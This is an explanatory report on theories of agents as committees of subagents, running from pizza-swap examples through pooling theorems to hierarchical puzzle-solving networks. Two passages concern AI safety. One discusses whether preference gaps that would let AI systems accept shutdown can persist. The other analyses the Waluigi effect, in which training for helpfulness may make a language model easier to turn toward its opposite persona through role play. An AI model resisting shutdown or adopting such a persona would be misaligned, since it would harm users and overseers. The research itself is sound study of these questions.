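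Even if people do bargain like this, it isn't clear that this requires several bargainers. A single man could predict his own behaviour and care about the prediction. Ainslie says that his theory needs neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. Positing interests adds a claim about which choices the man groups together, and we can test that claim by changing how he groups them. But positing an interest in getting drunk doesn't explain why he wants to get drunk, because we can describe that interest only by mentioning the goal.

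### A committee that has to agree

Ainslie's man has a clear preference at any one moment, but other agents seem to lack one. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse.

The agent's preferences are incomplete. It isn't indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, because an indifferent agent would swap either way, and would certainly do so for a small payment. Nor are its preferences cyclic, like preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which would let somebody charge the agent for a series of trades that left it where it started. No utility function can describe the agent's preferences, because the function would have to give pepperoni a higher number than mushroom, a lower one or the same one, and each of these implies swaps that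 the agent refuses.

A committee of two reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushroom, and the committee accepts a swap only if it makes neither worse off.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

Swapping plain cheese for pepperoni helps one member and leaves the other no worse off, so neither vetoes it. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom lowers the first member's utility from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes it.

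A committee like this can be built for any finite set of options, provided that the preferences never go in a circle. One way is to list every ranking of the options that respects all the agent's preferences and appoint one member for each. Where the agent has no preference between two options, the members will disagree about which is better, so at least one will veto a swap in either direction. Usually a smaller committee will do. Mathematicians call the smallest possible number of members the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

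Wentworth extends the argument to agents whose preferences depend on their past. His example is someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we count "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states, the preferences are no longer circular, and we can build a committee as before. Financial markets behave this way because their choices depend on which traders have become rich, and traders don't spontaneously give their money to one another.

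He suggests that human behaviour, too, approximates a committee's choices, and that this supports the idea of competing parts that constantly negotiate. He would bet that a future AI system that scanned a whole human brain and calculated its preferences would find something closer to several optimisers than to one.

The argument doesn't support the bet very well. We worked out the committee from the swaps, so it was bound to match them. Different committees can also match the same swaps. Suppose a woman has a pepperoni, mushroom or anchovy pizza and, whichever she has, won't swap it for either of the others. A committee of two members who rank the toppings in opposite orders can match this behaviour, whichever topping comes in the middle. Mushroom could be both members' second choice, or one member's favourite and the other's least favourite, and the woman's behaviour gives no reason to choose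 between these committees.

Somebody might also refuse to swap in either direction because she knows too little about the two options or doesn't have time to compare them. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, shows that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities still represents the agent's preferences. The mathematics is much the same, but we don't have to read the members of the set as agents.

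### Would the members make a deal?

Wentworth later decided that he had also been wrong to assume that the members could only vote on swaps, when they might make agreements with each other as well. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine that they are sharing a pizza and that each can veto a swap.

| Pizza | John Wentworth | David Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
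| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes.

The agreement has to be balanced. Suppose they expect 30 evenings on which they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and 90 on which they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. If they accept every swap, David gains 2 on each of the 30 evenings and loses 1 on each of the 90, which leaves him 30 worse off. So they draw lots when they sign, with a one-in-three chance that David gives up his veto. On average, they swap into anchovy 30 times and out of it 30 times. The net effect is that 30 mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, and each person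 expects to be 30 better off.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that members will keep making such agreements until none are left to make, and that the committee will then behave like a single expected utility maximiser. On this view, a divided committee is unstable because its members could still gain from further agreements.

They list several weaknesses in their argument. John and David ignore the future when they vote but plan for it when they sign, which is odd unless a designer or evolution signs for them. They may also disagree about which swaps are likely, so no single set of odds would suit both. Another problem arises if each knows things about his own tastes that the other doesn't. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller with private valuations cannot, in general, count on making every trade that would benefit them both.

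The philosopher Elliott Thornley had a practical reason to dispute the conclusion. He had proposed building AI systems with gaps in their preferences so that they would let people shut them down, and this would fail if such gaps always closed. In the online discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, he says the argument depends on a shortsighted rule for using the veto. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects a series of swaps if another available series would end in something at least as good for every member and better for at least one. If John and David can see that pepperoni will be on offer after anchovy, they will accept both swaps and need no contract. If they can't, they will keep their mushroom pizza without knowing they have missed anything, and so have no reason to change their preferences.

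Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead without knowing which swaps it will get. Thornley answered by treating the uncertain swap as a gamble. Suppose John and David have a one-in-four chance of being offered pepperoni after they take anchovy. The gamble is worth 1.5 to John (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3) and mushroom is worth 2, so he isn't making a mistake by refusing the gamble. For David, the gamble is worth 2.75 and mushroom is worth 1. They therefore still have no joint preference, and neither choice is a mistake by both their standards.

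Petersen (2023) gives a formal version of this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His rule lets an agent choose any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan beats, and he proves that the agent will never knowingly choose a sure loss, even when it doesn't know what will happen. He then asks whether following the rule would gradually fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, since it could just as well have set off towards the water.

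One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent settles everything when it picks its plan. That fairly describes what an observer would see, since an agent that picks one plan for its whole life may never reveal gaps in its preferences through its actions. Petersen answers that what the agent did is different from what it was permitted to do, and what it was permitted to do may be what matters for shutting down AI systems.

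Both sides weaken the inference from incomplete preferences to subagents. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a committee of subagents that can make contracts will tend to lose the gaps in its preferences, so an agent that looks unified could still contain subagents. If Thornley and Petersen are right, these gaps can last in an agent that has no subagents, such as the mule. The dispute suggests that an agent whose refusals come from subagents that can bargain should become more decisive when it faces the same kinds of swap many times.

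### Alice, Bob and the cake

The AI researcher Richard Ngo would rather keep the subagents and give up the single maximiser. In his 2025 theory of coalitional agency, an agent is made of subagents that cooperate and compete, and that are themselves made of subagents. He wants to extend Ainslie's work and active inference, among other ideas.

Ngo's starting point is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. Then the group must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For two members, Alice and Bob, this is

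$$W=a\,u_{\text{Alice}}+b\,u_{\text{Bob}}$$

where a and b are fixed weights.

Suppose Alice and Bob have a cake to share, and each values a share in proportion to its size. If Alice's weight is even slightly larger than Bob's, W is highest when she gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same W, so the group is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob. No choice of weights makes the group prefer to halve it. Ngo concludes that merging agents into a single utility maximiser is far too rigid.

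The problem comes from an assumption called independence. It implies that if a group is indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob, it must also be indifferent between either of these and tossing a coin to decide who gets it. Many people would think the coin toss is fairer. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects independence on similar grounds, arguing that rational agents should be able to commit to fairness by agreeing to it in advance.

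One critic, who posts as cousin_it, replies that two merging AI systems would want to reach the Pareto frontier, where neither can do better unless the other does worse. The merged agents that reach it are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum. Where the frontier is flat, as it is for the cake, Alice and Bob can toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become, so that each expects half a cake.

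This is a strong reply to the cake example. One of them will end up with no cake, which seems unfair, but each of them values half a cake for certain no more than an even chance of a whole one. The example also depends on their valuing every slice equally. If each extra slice is worth less to them than the one before, a group that gives their utilities equal weight will strictly prefer to halve the cake. For example, if each one's utility is the square root of their share, halving the cake gives a total of about 1.41, and giving it all to one of them gives 1.

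Ngo's better argument is about honesty. To maximise a weighted sum, the group needs to know its members' utilities, and a member can gain by exaggerating. If Alice claims to enjoy cake twice as much as she does, she gets all of it. Ngo therefore prefers procedures that give members a reason to be honest, and looks for them in markets, auctions and voting.

In a prediction market, members bet on what will happen, so those who misreport their beliefs can expect to lose money to those who don't. Some auctions also discourage misreporting. Suppose two departments of a firm bid from their own budgets for the use of a van, and the higher bidder gets it but pays the lower bid. The van is worth 8 to sales and 5 to repairs. If both bid honestly, sales gets the van and pays 5. If repairs bids 9 instead, it wins but pays 8 for something worth 5 to it.

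Voting is less reliable. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any voting rule that doesn't use chance and allows three or more possible winners, voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, unless one voter always decides the outcome. A coalition could avoid this by following one member's ballot, drawn at random. It could also vote on only two options, but then somebody would have to choose those options.

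The need for honesty also gives Ngo's side an answer to the argument from the frontier. Agents may want to reach the frontier but fail because they won't reveal the information needed to find it. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this can happen even with two traders and one object. But this answer works only if the agents can hide information from each other. Two AI systems that could inspect each other's code might not have this problem, and it isn't obvious that the parts of one mind can keep secrets from each other.

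Coalitional agency explains how a group's goals arise from its members' goals more explicitly than most accounts do. The rules of an auction or a market can be written down, and changing them should change what the coalition does. For example, if a person's parts bid for control from limited budgets, the person should give in to a strong desire more easily when they have not acted on it for some time. But the cake example and the theorem are about how agents ought to combine, and neither is evidence that a person's brain contains anything like Alice and Bob. The theory also leaves open how to combine conflicting beliefs, though logarithmic pooling is one candidate.

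### The coffee-seeking part, under supervision

Subagents need not be equals. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. Baking the cake is a final goal, which he values for its own sake, while getting cocoa is an instrumental goal, which he values only as far as it helps him bake the cake.

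A 2026 proposal redescribes this difference in terms of how closely subagents are managed. When part of a mind can't do something directly, it may start a subagent that would, if left alone, pursue its task regardless of anything else. Suppose somebody wants caffeine and starts a subagent to get coffee, but the machine is broken and tea would do. The subagent should now stop, rather than make the person go to a café or sabotage their attempt to make tea. So the parent process restricts it, for example by limiting what it can consider, changing it without its consent, or shutting it down. A goal looks instrumental when the subagent pursuing it is closely managed, and final when no other part can overrule that subagent. Some goals would fall in between, but the proposal suggests that goals tend to be near one end or the other.

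This view has the advantage of allowing for goals that start as means and later persist for their own sake. A man who first made money to support his family may go on making it after they have all they need. Under the proposal, restrictions strict enough to block a few of a subagent's unwanted actions also block many useful ones, so a parent process may do better by choosing subagents whose own values make them honest and cooperative. These claims come from informal observation, not experiments.

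Making coffee probably doesn't require a subagent. If a satellite navigator is routing a driver through Leeds and she changes her destination, it can drop Leeds without restraining anything that wants to go there, because Leeds was only a step in a plan. If the woman who wanted coffee switches to tea as easily, a plan explains her behaviour as well as a managed subagent does.

Evidence for a subagent would have to come from cases in which the management of goals fails. Someone might decide on tea and then find herself at the coffee machine with a cup in her hand. That could be a habit, which repeats the same movements without pursuing anything. If she found the machine unplugged and, still meaning to have tea, started looking for the socket, it would be more reasonable to suspect that part of her was still pursuing coffee. We would then need to explain how that part pursues it. We would also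 need to explain the final goals, since all we learn from the proposal is that nothing manages them. There doesn't have to be a single manager at the top, because several parts could restrain each other.

### When is there really a committee?

Suppose a restaurant lets diners at two tables swap their pizza for one with different toppings. At one table, a couple are sharing a pizza. She wants pepperoni, he wants mushroom, and either can refuse a swap. At the other, a man eating alone follows a rule he learned as a child, never to give up a topping he already has. Both tables will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. Neither will swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

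Wentworth's method produces the same committee for both tables. That committee represents both patterns of choice equally well, but its members cause the pattern only at the couple's table. We can tell the difference by removing a person. If the woman goes home, her partner will happily swap pepperoni for mushroom. The man at the other table is alone, and he will keep refusing until he changes his rule.

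Markets resemble the couple because an economist can identify the traders and see what happens when one goes bankrupt. For a person torn between two options, a neuroscientist would need to find something, perhaps a drug or an injury, that removed one supposed veto and left the other. She would also have to predict which swaps the person would then accept.

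## Does the mathematics of composite agents rule anything out?

The pizza committees were bound to fit the choices we built them from. A mathematical theory could do better by proving that some agents can't be committees, or that some agents could never form one. A few such proofs now exist, but the same work shows that infinitely many committees fit a single pattern of behaviour, so we can rarely identify an agent's members from the mathematics alone.

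### What Kulveit asks for

Jan Kulveit sets three requirements for a theory of agents made of agents. First, it must use the same kind of object at every level. A theory that describes workers as agents who vote, and the result of the vote as a contract, fails because a contract isn't an agent. Second, it must be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the larger agent gains agency at its members' expense. For example, a firm may believe something its employees don't, or want them to be more loyal. Third, its objects must represent intentions. Kulveit thinks Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames comes close to meeting these requirements, but suits actions better than beliefs or goals.

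He hopes for something like game theory, which gave people who studied wars, board games and gambling a shared mathematics of conflict and cooperation. He especially wants to be able to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He says some people seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their own motives.

### Agents as probabilities

Suppose a woman orders coffee on 90% of her visits to a café, tea on 8% and juice on 2%. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) would represent her by those three probabilities. In active inference, an agent predicts the outcomes it favours. The paper adopts this idea, so the probabilities describe both what she does and what she wants. The value she puts on an outcome is the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.11 for coffee, −2.53 for tea and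 −3.91 for juice. The paper uses logarithms because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of their training text.

A composite agent is the logarithmic pool of its members. To find it, we multiply the members' probabilities for each outcome, each raised to a weight, and rescale the results to sum to one:

$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here P<sub>i</sub>(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o, the weights β<sub>i</sub> sum to one, and Z is the rescaling constant. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so this is Harsanyi's weighted sum again, with log probabilities as the utilities. A member that gives an outcome almost no probability can come close to vetoing it.

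A member gains from joining if it does better, by its own values, when the committee chooses than when it chooses alone:

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i]-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement exactly, because pooling probability distributions gives another probability distribution. We can also replace a member with several smaller ones without changing the committee's behaviour, as long as they pool to the original member's distribution and divide its weight among them.

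It is less clear that the theory represents intentions. Lee and colleagues begin by giving each agent separate beliefs and values, but their main results use one distribution for both, so they represent a man who expects rain on his wedding day in the same way as a man who wants it.

### When can every member gain?

If there are only two possible outcomes, the members can't all gain. Suppose one member orders coffee 60% of the time and another 90%, and both otherwise order tea. (The examples with drinks in this section are this report's own arithmetic.) With equal weights, their pool orders coffee about 79% of the time. Both prefer coffee, so each gains only if the committee orders it more often than that member would alone. The first gains about 0.08 and the second loses about 0.25. In general, if x<sub>i</sub> is the probability that a member gives to coffee and x is the pool's, then

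$$\Delta_i=(x-x_i)\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$$

The pool always lies between the two members. If they have the same favourite, the one who favours it more strongly loses, and if they have different favourites, both lose. This is Theorem 8 in the paper.

With three or more outcomes, every member can gain (Theorem 9). Suppose one member orders coffee, tea and juice with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the other with probabilities 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. Their equal-weight pool is about (0.918, 0.041, 0.041), and each gains about 0.016. They agree about coffee but have different second choices, so multiplying their probabilities makes both second choices less likely and coffee more likely.

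The proof uses the same idea. All the members share a favourite, and each has a private second choice that the others consider extremely unlikely. This works for any weights unless one member has all the weight. The construction needs one more outcome than there are members, but we can extend it to any number of members with only three outcomes by copying some of the members.

The members can't all gain if the committee averages their probabilities instead of multiplying them (Theorem 10). Averaging amounts to drawing lots and letting the winner choose. In the example, the committee would then order coffee 90% of the time and tea and juice 5% each, and each member would lose about 0.04. The general proof adds up the members' gains, multiplied by their weights:

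$$\sum_i\beta_i\Delta_i=\Bigl[\sum_i\beta_iH(P_i)-H(P)\Bigr]-\sum_i\beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i)$$

H measures how random a distribution is, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Averaging different distributions produces one that is more random than they are on average, so the bracket is negative. The whole sum is therefore negative, so at least one agent must lose.

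These results depend heavily on what counts as a gain. By its own values, the first member in our example would do best if it always had coffee. That would raise its expected value from −0.375 to −0.105, about 17 times the gain it gets from joining. It doesn't do this alone because Lee and colleagues assume that an agent acts by drawing at random from its own distribution. The committee helps it partly by making it less random, which it might have managed without a partner. So mutual gain in this sense may not be what would hold a real committee together.

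### Splitting an agent, and agents that can't combine

Any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be a committee of two, or of any larger number, with no two members alike and none of them a copy of the whole (Theorem 11). We can choose the weights in advance, provided that at least two are above zero. To split an agent P into two members of equal weight, we choose almost any second member we like and solve for the first:

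$$P_1\propto\frac{P^2}{P_2}$$

The committee orders coffee 92% of the time. We could still say that one of its two members orders tea 80% of the time. By the formula, the other member must then order coffee 99.8% of the time, and together they produce exactly the same orders as before.

A theorist can even choose some of the committee's members in advance. If those members all give every outcome some probability, she can find others that complete the committee (Theorem 12), provided that she adds at least two and gives nonzero weight to the one she solves for. If the theorist is convinced that the woman has a tea-seeking part, no set of odds for a single visit could prove her wrong.

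Requiring every member to gain rules out the tea drinker's committee with the coffee fanatic, because the tea drinker loses about 1.6 by joining. But the requirement can hold at one level and fail at the next, because a member P<sub>1</sub> can gain (Δ > 0) while one of the parts that pool to P<sub>1</sub> loses (Δ < 0) (Theorem 14). For example, we can split the member with probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) into two equal parts, one of which would order tea 60% of the time and each of the other drinks 20%. The member gains 0.016 from the committee, but this part of it loses about 0.61.

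That partly meets Kulveit's second requirement, since it describes a real conflict between levels. For example, a sales department might benefit from a merger that ruins one of its teams. The theory explains less about how such conflicts unfold, because it covers only one step at a time and gives members no way to bargain or leave.

Some sets of agents can't combine to everyone's benefit, whatever weights they have. For any number of members, Lee and colleagues construct a set in which every choice of positive weights leaves at least one member with Δ<sub>i</sub> < 0 (Theorem 16). The detailed proof in the appendix assumes that each weight is above some minimum, which can be as small as we like. In the proof, each member is nearly certain of a different outcome. For example, if three people each order a different drink 98% of the time, their equal-weight pool orders each drink a third of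 the time, and Δ<sub>i</sub> is about −3 for each person. Giving one of them more weight doesn't help the other two.

The theory also rules out an agent that chooses evenly among all the options being a committee in which every member strictly gains, because no member can gain from a committee that chooses this way. This result is narrow. An agent that chooses almost evenly may still be such a committee, and if an agent can be split so that every member gains, so can any other agent that behaves nearly the same.

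### Two committees, one set of orders

Requiring every member to gain also doesn't determine which committee an agent is. In each of the two committees below, the members have equal weight, and the figures are rounded.

| | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First committee: Ann | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| First committee: Ben | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Second committee: Cath | 0.879 | 0.106 | 0.014 | 0.030 |
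| Second committee: Dev | 0.879 | 0.014 | 0.106 | 0.030 |
| What either committee orders | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | |

Somebody who saw only the orders could never tell whether they came from Ann and Ben or from Cath and Dev. A whole range of committees between these two would order the same drinks and benefit all their members. We could try to pick the committee whose members gain most, but nothing in the theory implies that real agents form that way.

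Lee and colleagues do try to rule out one cheap way of making committees, which is to copy an agent and change each copy slightly. Their main text makes this sound impossible for any agent, if every copy has to gain. The theorem in the appendix (Theorem 55) has a condition. It writes each member as a slightly tilted version of the whole,

$$P_i\propto P\,e^{\varepsilon h_i},\qquad \sum_i\beta_ih_i=0,$$

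where h<sub>i</sub> is the direction of the tilt and ε is its size. It then assumes that at least one of the tilts is correlated with log P. For small tilts, each member's gain depends almost entirely on this correlation. The weighted gains cancel out to this level of accuracy, so if one member gains, another loses.

The theorem does not cover our committees. Each member leans towards one of tea and juice exactly as much as it leans away from the other, and the whole orders the two equally often. No member's tilt is therefore correlated with log P, and smaller effects determine who gains. Members with probabilities of about (0.918, 0.045, 0.037) and (0.918, 0.037, 0.045) are nearly copies of the whole, yet each gains about 0.0003. Near-copies can therefore all benefit, contrary to the impression that the paper's summary gives. Most ways of making near-copies would still fail to benefit every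 member, because the tilts have to balance exactly.

### How could we tell the committees apart?

As with the couple sharing a pizza, the most direct test would be to remove a member. If Ben goes home, Ann will order tea on 8% of visits. If Dev goes home, Cath will order it on 10.6%. Making one member more influential is a weaker test, because the two committees pass through the same sets of odds as their weights change. Ann and Ben will order tea 5.7% of the time if Ann's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and so will Cath and Dev if Cath's weight rises to 0.67. An observer would have to know how far the weights had moved to tell the committees apart. The one exception is that no change in weights can make Ann and Ben order tea more than 8% of the time, so a month in which tea reached 10% would be evidence that the committee was not Ann and Ben.

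We might also look for members inside a neural network. A typical network ends by giving each possible output a score, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so averaging the scores of two separately trained networks gives exactly a logarithmic pool. An engineer who does this knows which networks are the members and can switch either off. Within a single network, many components add to the final scores, and a theorist can group them in many ways. A grouping can explain something only if evidence singles it out, and the theorems don't supply that evidence.

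A rule that favours simpler descriptions would help in a different way. For one visit to the café, the simplest description is the woman's odds, with no committee. But suppose we know her odds on ten kinds of occasion, such as cold mornings and late evenings. Each occasion has three probabilities that sum to one, so we need two numbers per occasion, or 20 in total. If the same two members are present each time and only their weights vary, we need four numbers to describe the members and ten for the weights, or 14 in total. The committee would then be a real pattern by Dennett's standard. The committee description could also turn out to be false, because most sets of ten odds don't fit any committee of two.

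Even so, simplicity would give us no reason to prefer Ann and Ben over Cath and Dev. Both pairs take the same number of figures to describe and, unless tea rises above 8%, fit the same occasions. Behaviour across many situations could therefore give us a good reason to believe in a committee of two without showing how extreme its members are. To learn that, we would still need to silence one of them or find them inside the agent.

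### Two people tossing coins

The theory of pooling is about how a whole might divide. In a review of Kulveit's dialogue, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy instead starts with individual agents and asks which groups of them count as a single agent. She isn't entirely convinced that hierarchies of agents are important, but she thinks this question needs an answer. If we could regard a person as one agent anyway, we might not have to worry about whether people are made of several.

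In her toy model, an agent has a set of possible decisions, and a known process determines the chances of each outcome from the agent's decision and the state of the world. We can credit the agent with intent if its actual decision is the best one, with no ties, for some combination of beliefs and utility function:

$$d^*=\text{the unique maximum over } d \text{ of } \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\zeta(d),\,o\sim G(d,w)}[u(o)]$$

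Here d is a decision, w a state of the world, o an outcome, G the process that produces outcomes and u the utility function. ζ(d) is what the agent believes about the world if it decides on d. To test a group, we treat its members' decisions as one joint decision and everyone else's decisions as part of the world. The group has collective intent if its joint decision passes the same test.

Suppose two people each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss a coin. Considered alone, the first person can have intent, because we can say that she wants the two results to match and believes the other person will choose the opposite side if she chooses heads or tails.

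| Her decision | What she believes the other does | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Toss a coin | Heads | 1/2 |

Tossing the coin is better for her than any other decision. The second person can also have intent if he wants the results to differ and believes she will copy any definite choice he makes.

Together, however, they have no intent. The two tosses make heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails equally likely, so their expected utility is the average of the four outcomes' utilities, which can't exceed the largest of them. Whatever the pair wants, some fixed combination of choices is therefore at least as good as tossing coins, so tossing coins can't be the single best decision. Two people who both choose heads do have collective intent, since heads–heads is the single best choice for a pair that wants exactly that.

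So this model does rule something out. It treats groups and individuals as the same kind of object, as Kulveit wants, and represents beliefs and desires separately. But it makes intent very easy to attribute to individuals, because we can give them strange beliefs, much as McGregor and colleagues could for any system. The first woman has to believe that somebody in another room will respond to a choice he can't see. We can't do the same for the pair, because there is nobody outside it for them to have odd beliefs about.

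The model also does not distinguish two friends who planned to choose heads from two strangers who both happened to, since both pairs pass its test for collective intent. We could tell the pairs apart by giving one member of each a reason to switch and seeing whether the other adjusts, but the model considers only a single decision. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic and says that a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

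### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their mathematics to the Waluigi effect in language models, named after the wicked counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi. After developers train a model to be helpful, users may find it easier to draw out the opposite behaviour, often through role play. In the theory, Luigi and Waluigi are personas, which are characters with stable traits and apparent goals that the model produces in its text and actions. Each persona is a member of the pool.

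Suppose training gives Luigi more weight, but the developers also keep the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, to preserve its abilities. Something then has to push back against Luigi. Lee and colleagues represent each persona's push by v, its log probabilities minus their average, and call a persona opposed if its push is negatively correlated with Luigi's. They conclude (Theorem 19) that if Waluigi is the only opposed persona, and no other persona loses weight, his weight must rise by at least

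$$\frac{\delta\,\|v_L\|^2-(\varepsilon+r)\,\|v_L\|}{|\langle v_W,v_L\rangle|}$$

whenever this number is positive. δ is the weight that Luigi gains, ε is the largest permitted change in behaviour and r is a small error. ‖v<sub>L</sub>‖ is the strength of Luigi's push, and the denominator measures how strongly Waluigi opposes it.

Taken literally, these conditions can't all hold. The weights must still sum to one, so if Luigi gains weight and only Waluigi may lose any, Waluigi must lose some. The argument works if the weight can come instead from neutral personas, whose push is uncorrelated with Luigi's.

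This example of the repaired version again uses this report's own numbers. Luigi gives kind and rude replies in a ratio of 4 to 1, Waluigi in a ratio of 1 to 4, and a neutral persona gives them equally often. Their weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the model is kind 57% of the time. If training raises Luigi's weight to 0.5 and behaviour has to stay exactly the same, still kind 57% of the time, Waluigi's weight must rise to 0.3 and the neutral persona's must fall to 0.2. Now suppose a user's prompt reduces Luigi's weight to zero, and the others share his weight in proportion to their own. The model would have been rude 61% of the time before training, and after training it is rude 70% of the time.

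This would explain why a model that seems unchanged has become easier to corrupt. But the theory doesn't make this inevitable. The general form of the theorem allows Luigi to take weight from other helpful personas, which can keep behaviour nearly the same without an offsetting increase in Waluigi's weight. Developers could also let the model's behaviour change more, since changing it is often the reason for training.

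A bigger difficulty in applying the theorem to a real model is that any model's behaviour at one step can be split in endless ways, many of which include no component like Waluigi. A rise in Waluigi's weight is a fact about the model only if the model really has such a part. The paper reports no experiments that look for one, and Lee and colleagues say that their personas need not correspond to any circuit in a trained network. They call the names "heuristic" and describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline, which relies on a finite set of outcomes and on approximations that hold only for small changes. An experimenter could test the idea by finding an internal component that makes replies rude, then checking whether training for kindness strengthens it even while the replies stay much the same.

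Theorem 21 also shows that bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing him can be better than only strengthening Luigi. Bringing Waluigi out gives developers one more direction in which to push the model. If that direction is new and is correlated with the bad outcome, they can reduce the chance of the outcome further for the same small change in behaviour. The proof allows both strategies the same amount of change, but it doesn't count the training that brings Waluigi out. Developers who tried this might have to make the model worse first, and the theorem puts no limit on how much worse.

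## Has describing AI systems as hierarchies or committees explained what they do?

Engineers can study how a part of an AI system affects its behaviour by switching the part off, swapping in one from elsewhere, or retraining the whole system without it. Nobody can do this with the supposed members of a person's inner committee. Researchers who ran such tests on a network designed as a hierarchy found that the hierarchy contributed little. Others have found something like a hierarchy in networks that were not designed to have one.

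### A planner and a worker

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, is a small neural network that solves puzzles. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say they took the idea from the brain, where higher areas work more slowly than lower ones. The network has a fast module and a slow one:

$$z_L\leftarrow f_L(z_L,z_H,x)\ \text{ several times, then }\ z_H\leftarrow f_H(z_H,z_L)\ \text{ once}$$

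Here x is the puzzle, f<sub>L</sub> and f<sub>H</sub> are the fast and slow modules, and z<sub>L</sub> and z<sub>H</sub> are their current states. After a few cycles, the network computes its answer from the slow module's state. An outer loop can then feed both states back in for another attempt, up to 16 times.

Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as directing the overall strategy and the fast one as carrying out the search. The network has 27 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), very few compared with language models, and was trained on only about 1,000 examples. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that involve working out from a few examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. One of OpenAI's models at the time, o3-mini-high, scored 34.5%.

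ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested how much HRM's two modules contribute to its score. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports that HRM scored a respectable 32% on a hidden set of puzzles. But when the testers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the standard design behind language models, the score came within about five points of HRM's. They hadn't tuned the transformer, and HRM also uses more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

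The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one extra attempt added 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. Training with more attempts added over 15 points even when the network had only one attempt during testing. The loop only feeds the network's last attempt back into it for another try, with no strategy for directing it.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, later built a smaller model in which a single network does the work of both modules. The table gives the share of very hard Sudokus that different versions solved, as reported in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025).

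| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| Her model: one network, two states | 87.4% |
| The same with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| The same with only one state | 71.9% |
| The same with seven states | 77.6% |
| The same with HRM's shortcut in training | 56.5% |

She argues that the slow state is the current answer and the fast state is the working behind it, so "hierarchy is not needed". This goes a little further than her results. Her network still updates its working six times for each update of its answer, and it did much worse when it had to keep both in one state. The last row also suggests that much of her improvement is unrelated to levels. HRM's training traces errors back through only the last update of each module, while hers does so through a whole cycle. Her experiments are evidence against the planner but support keeping the answer separate from the working.

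If the slow module were a planner, it should serve as one on every puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested this by interfering with the two states while HRM was running. On Sudoku, erasing the slow state lowered accuracy more at later steps, from 6.8 points at the first step to 26 at the last. Preventing the slow state from changing after the first step lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while doing the same to the fast state had almost no effect. These results fit the idea that the slow state holds the developing solution.

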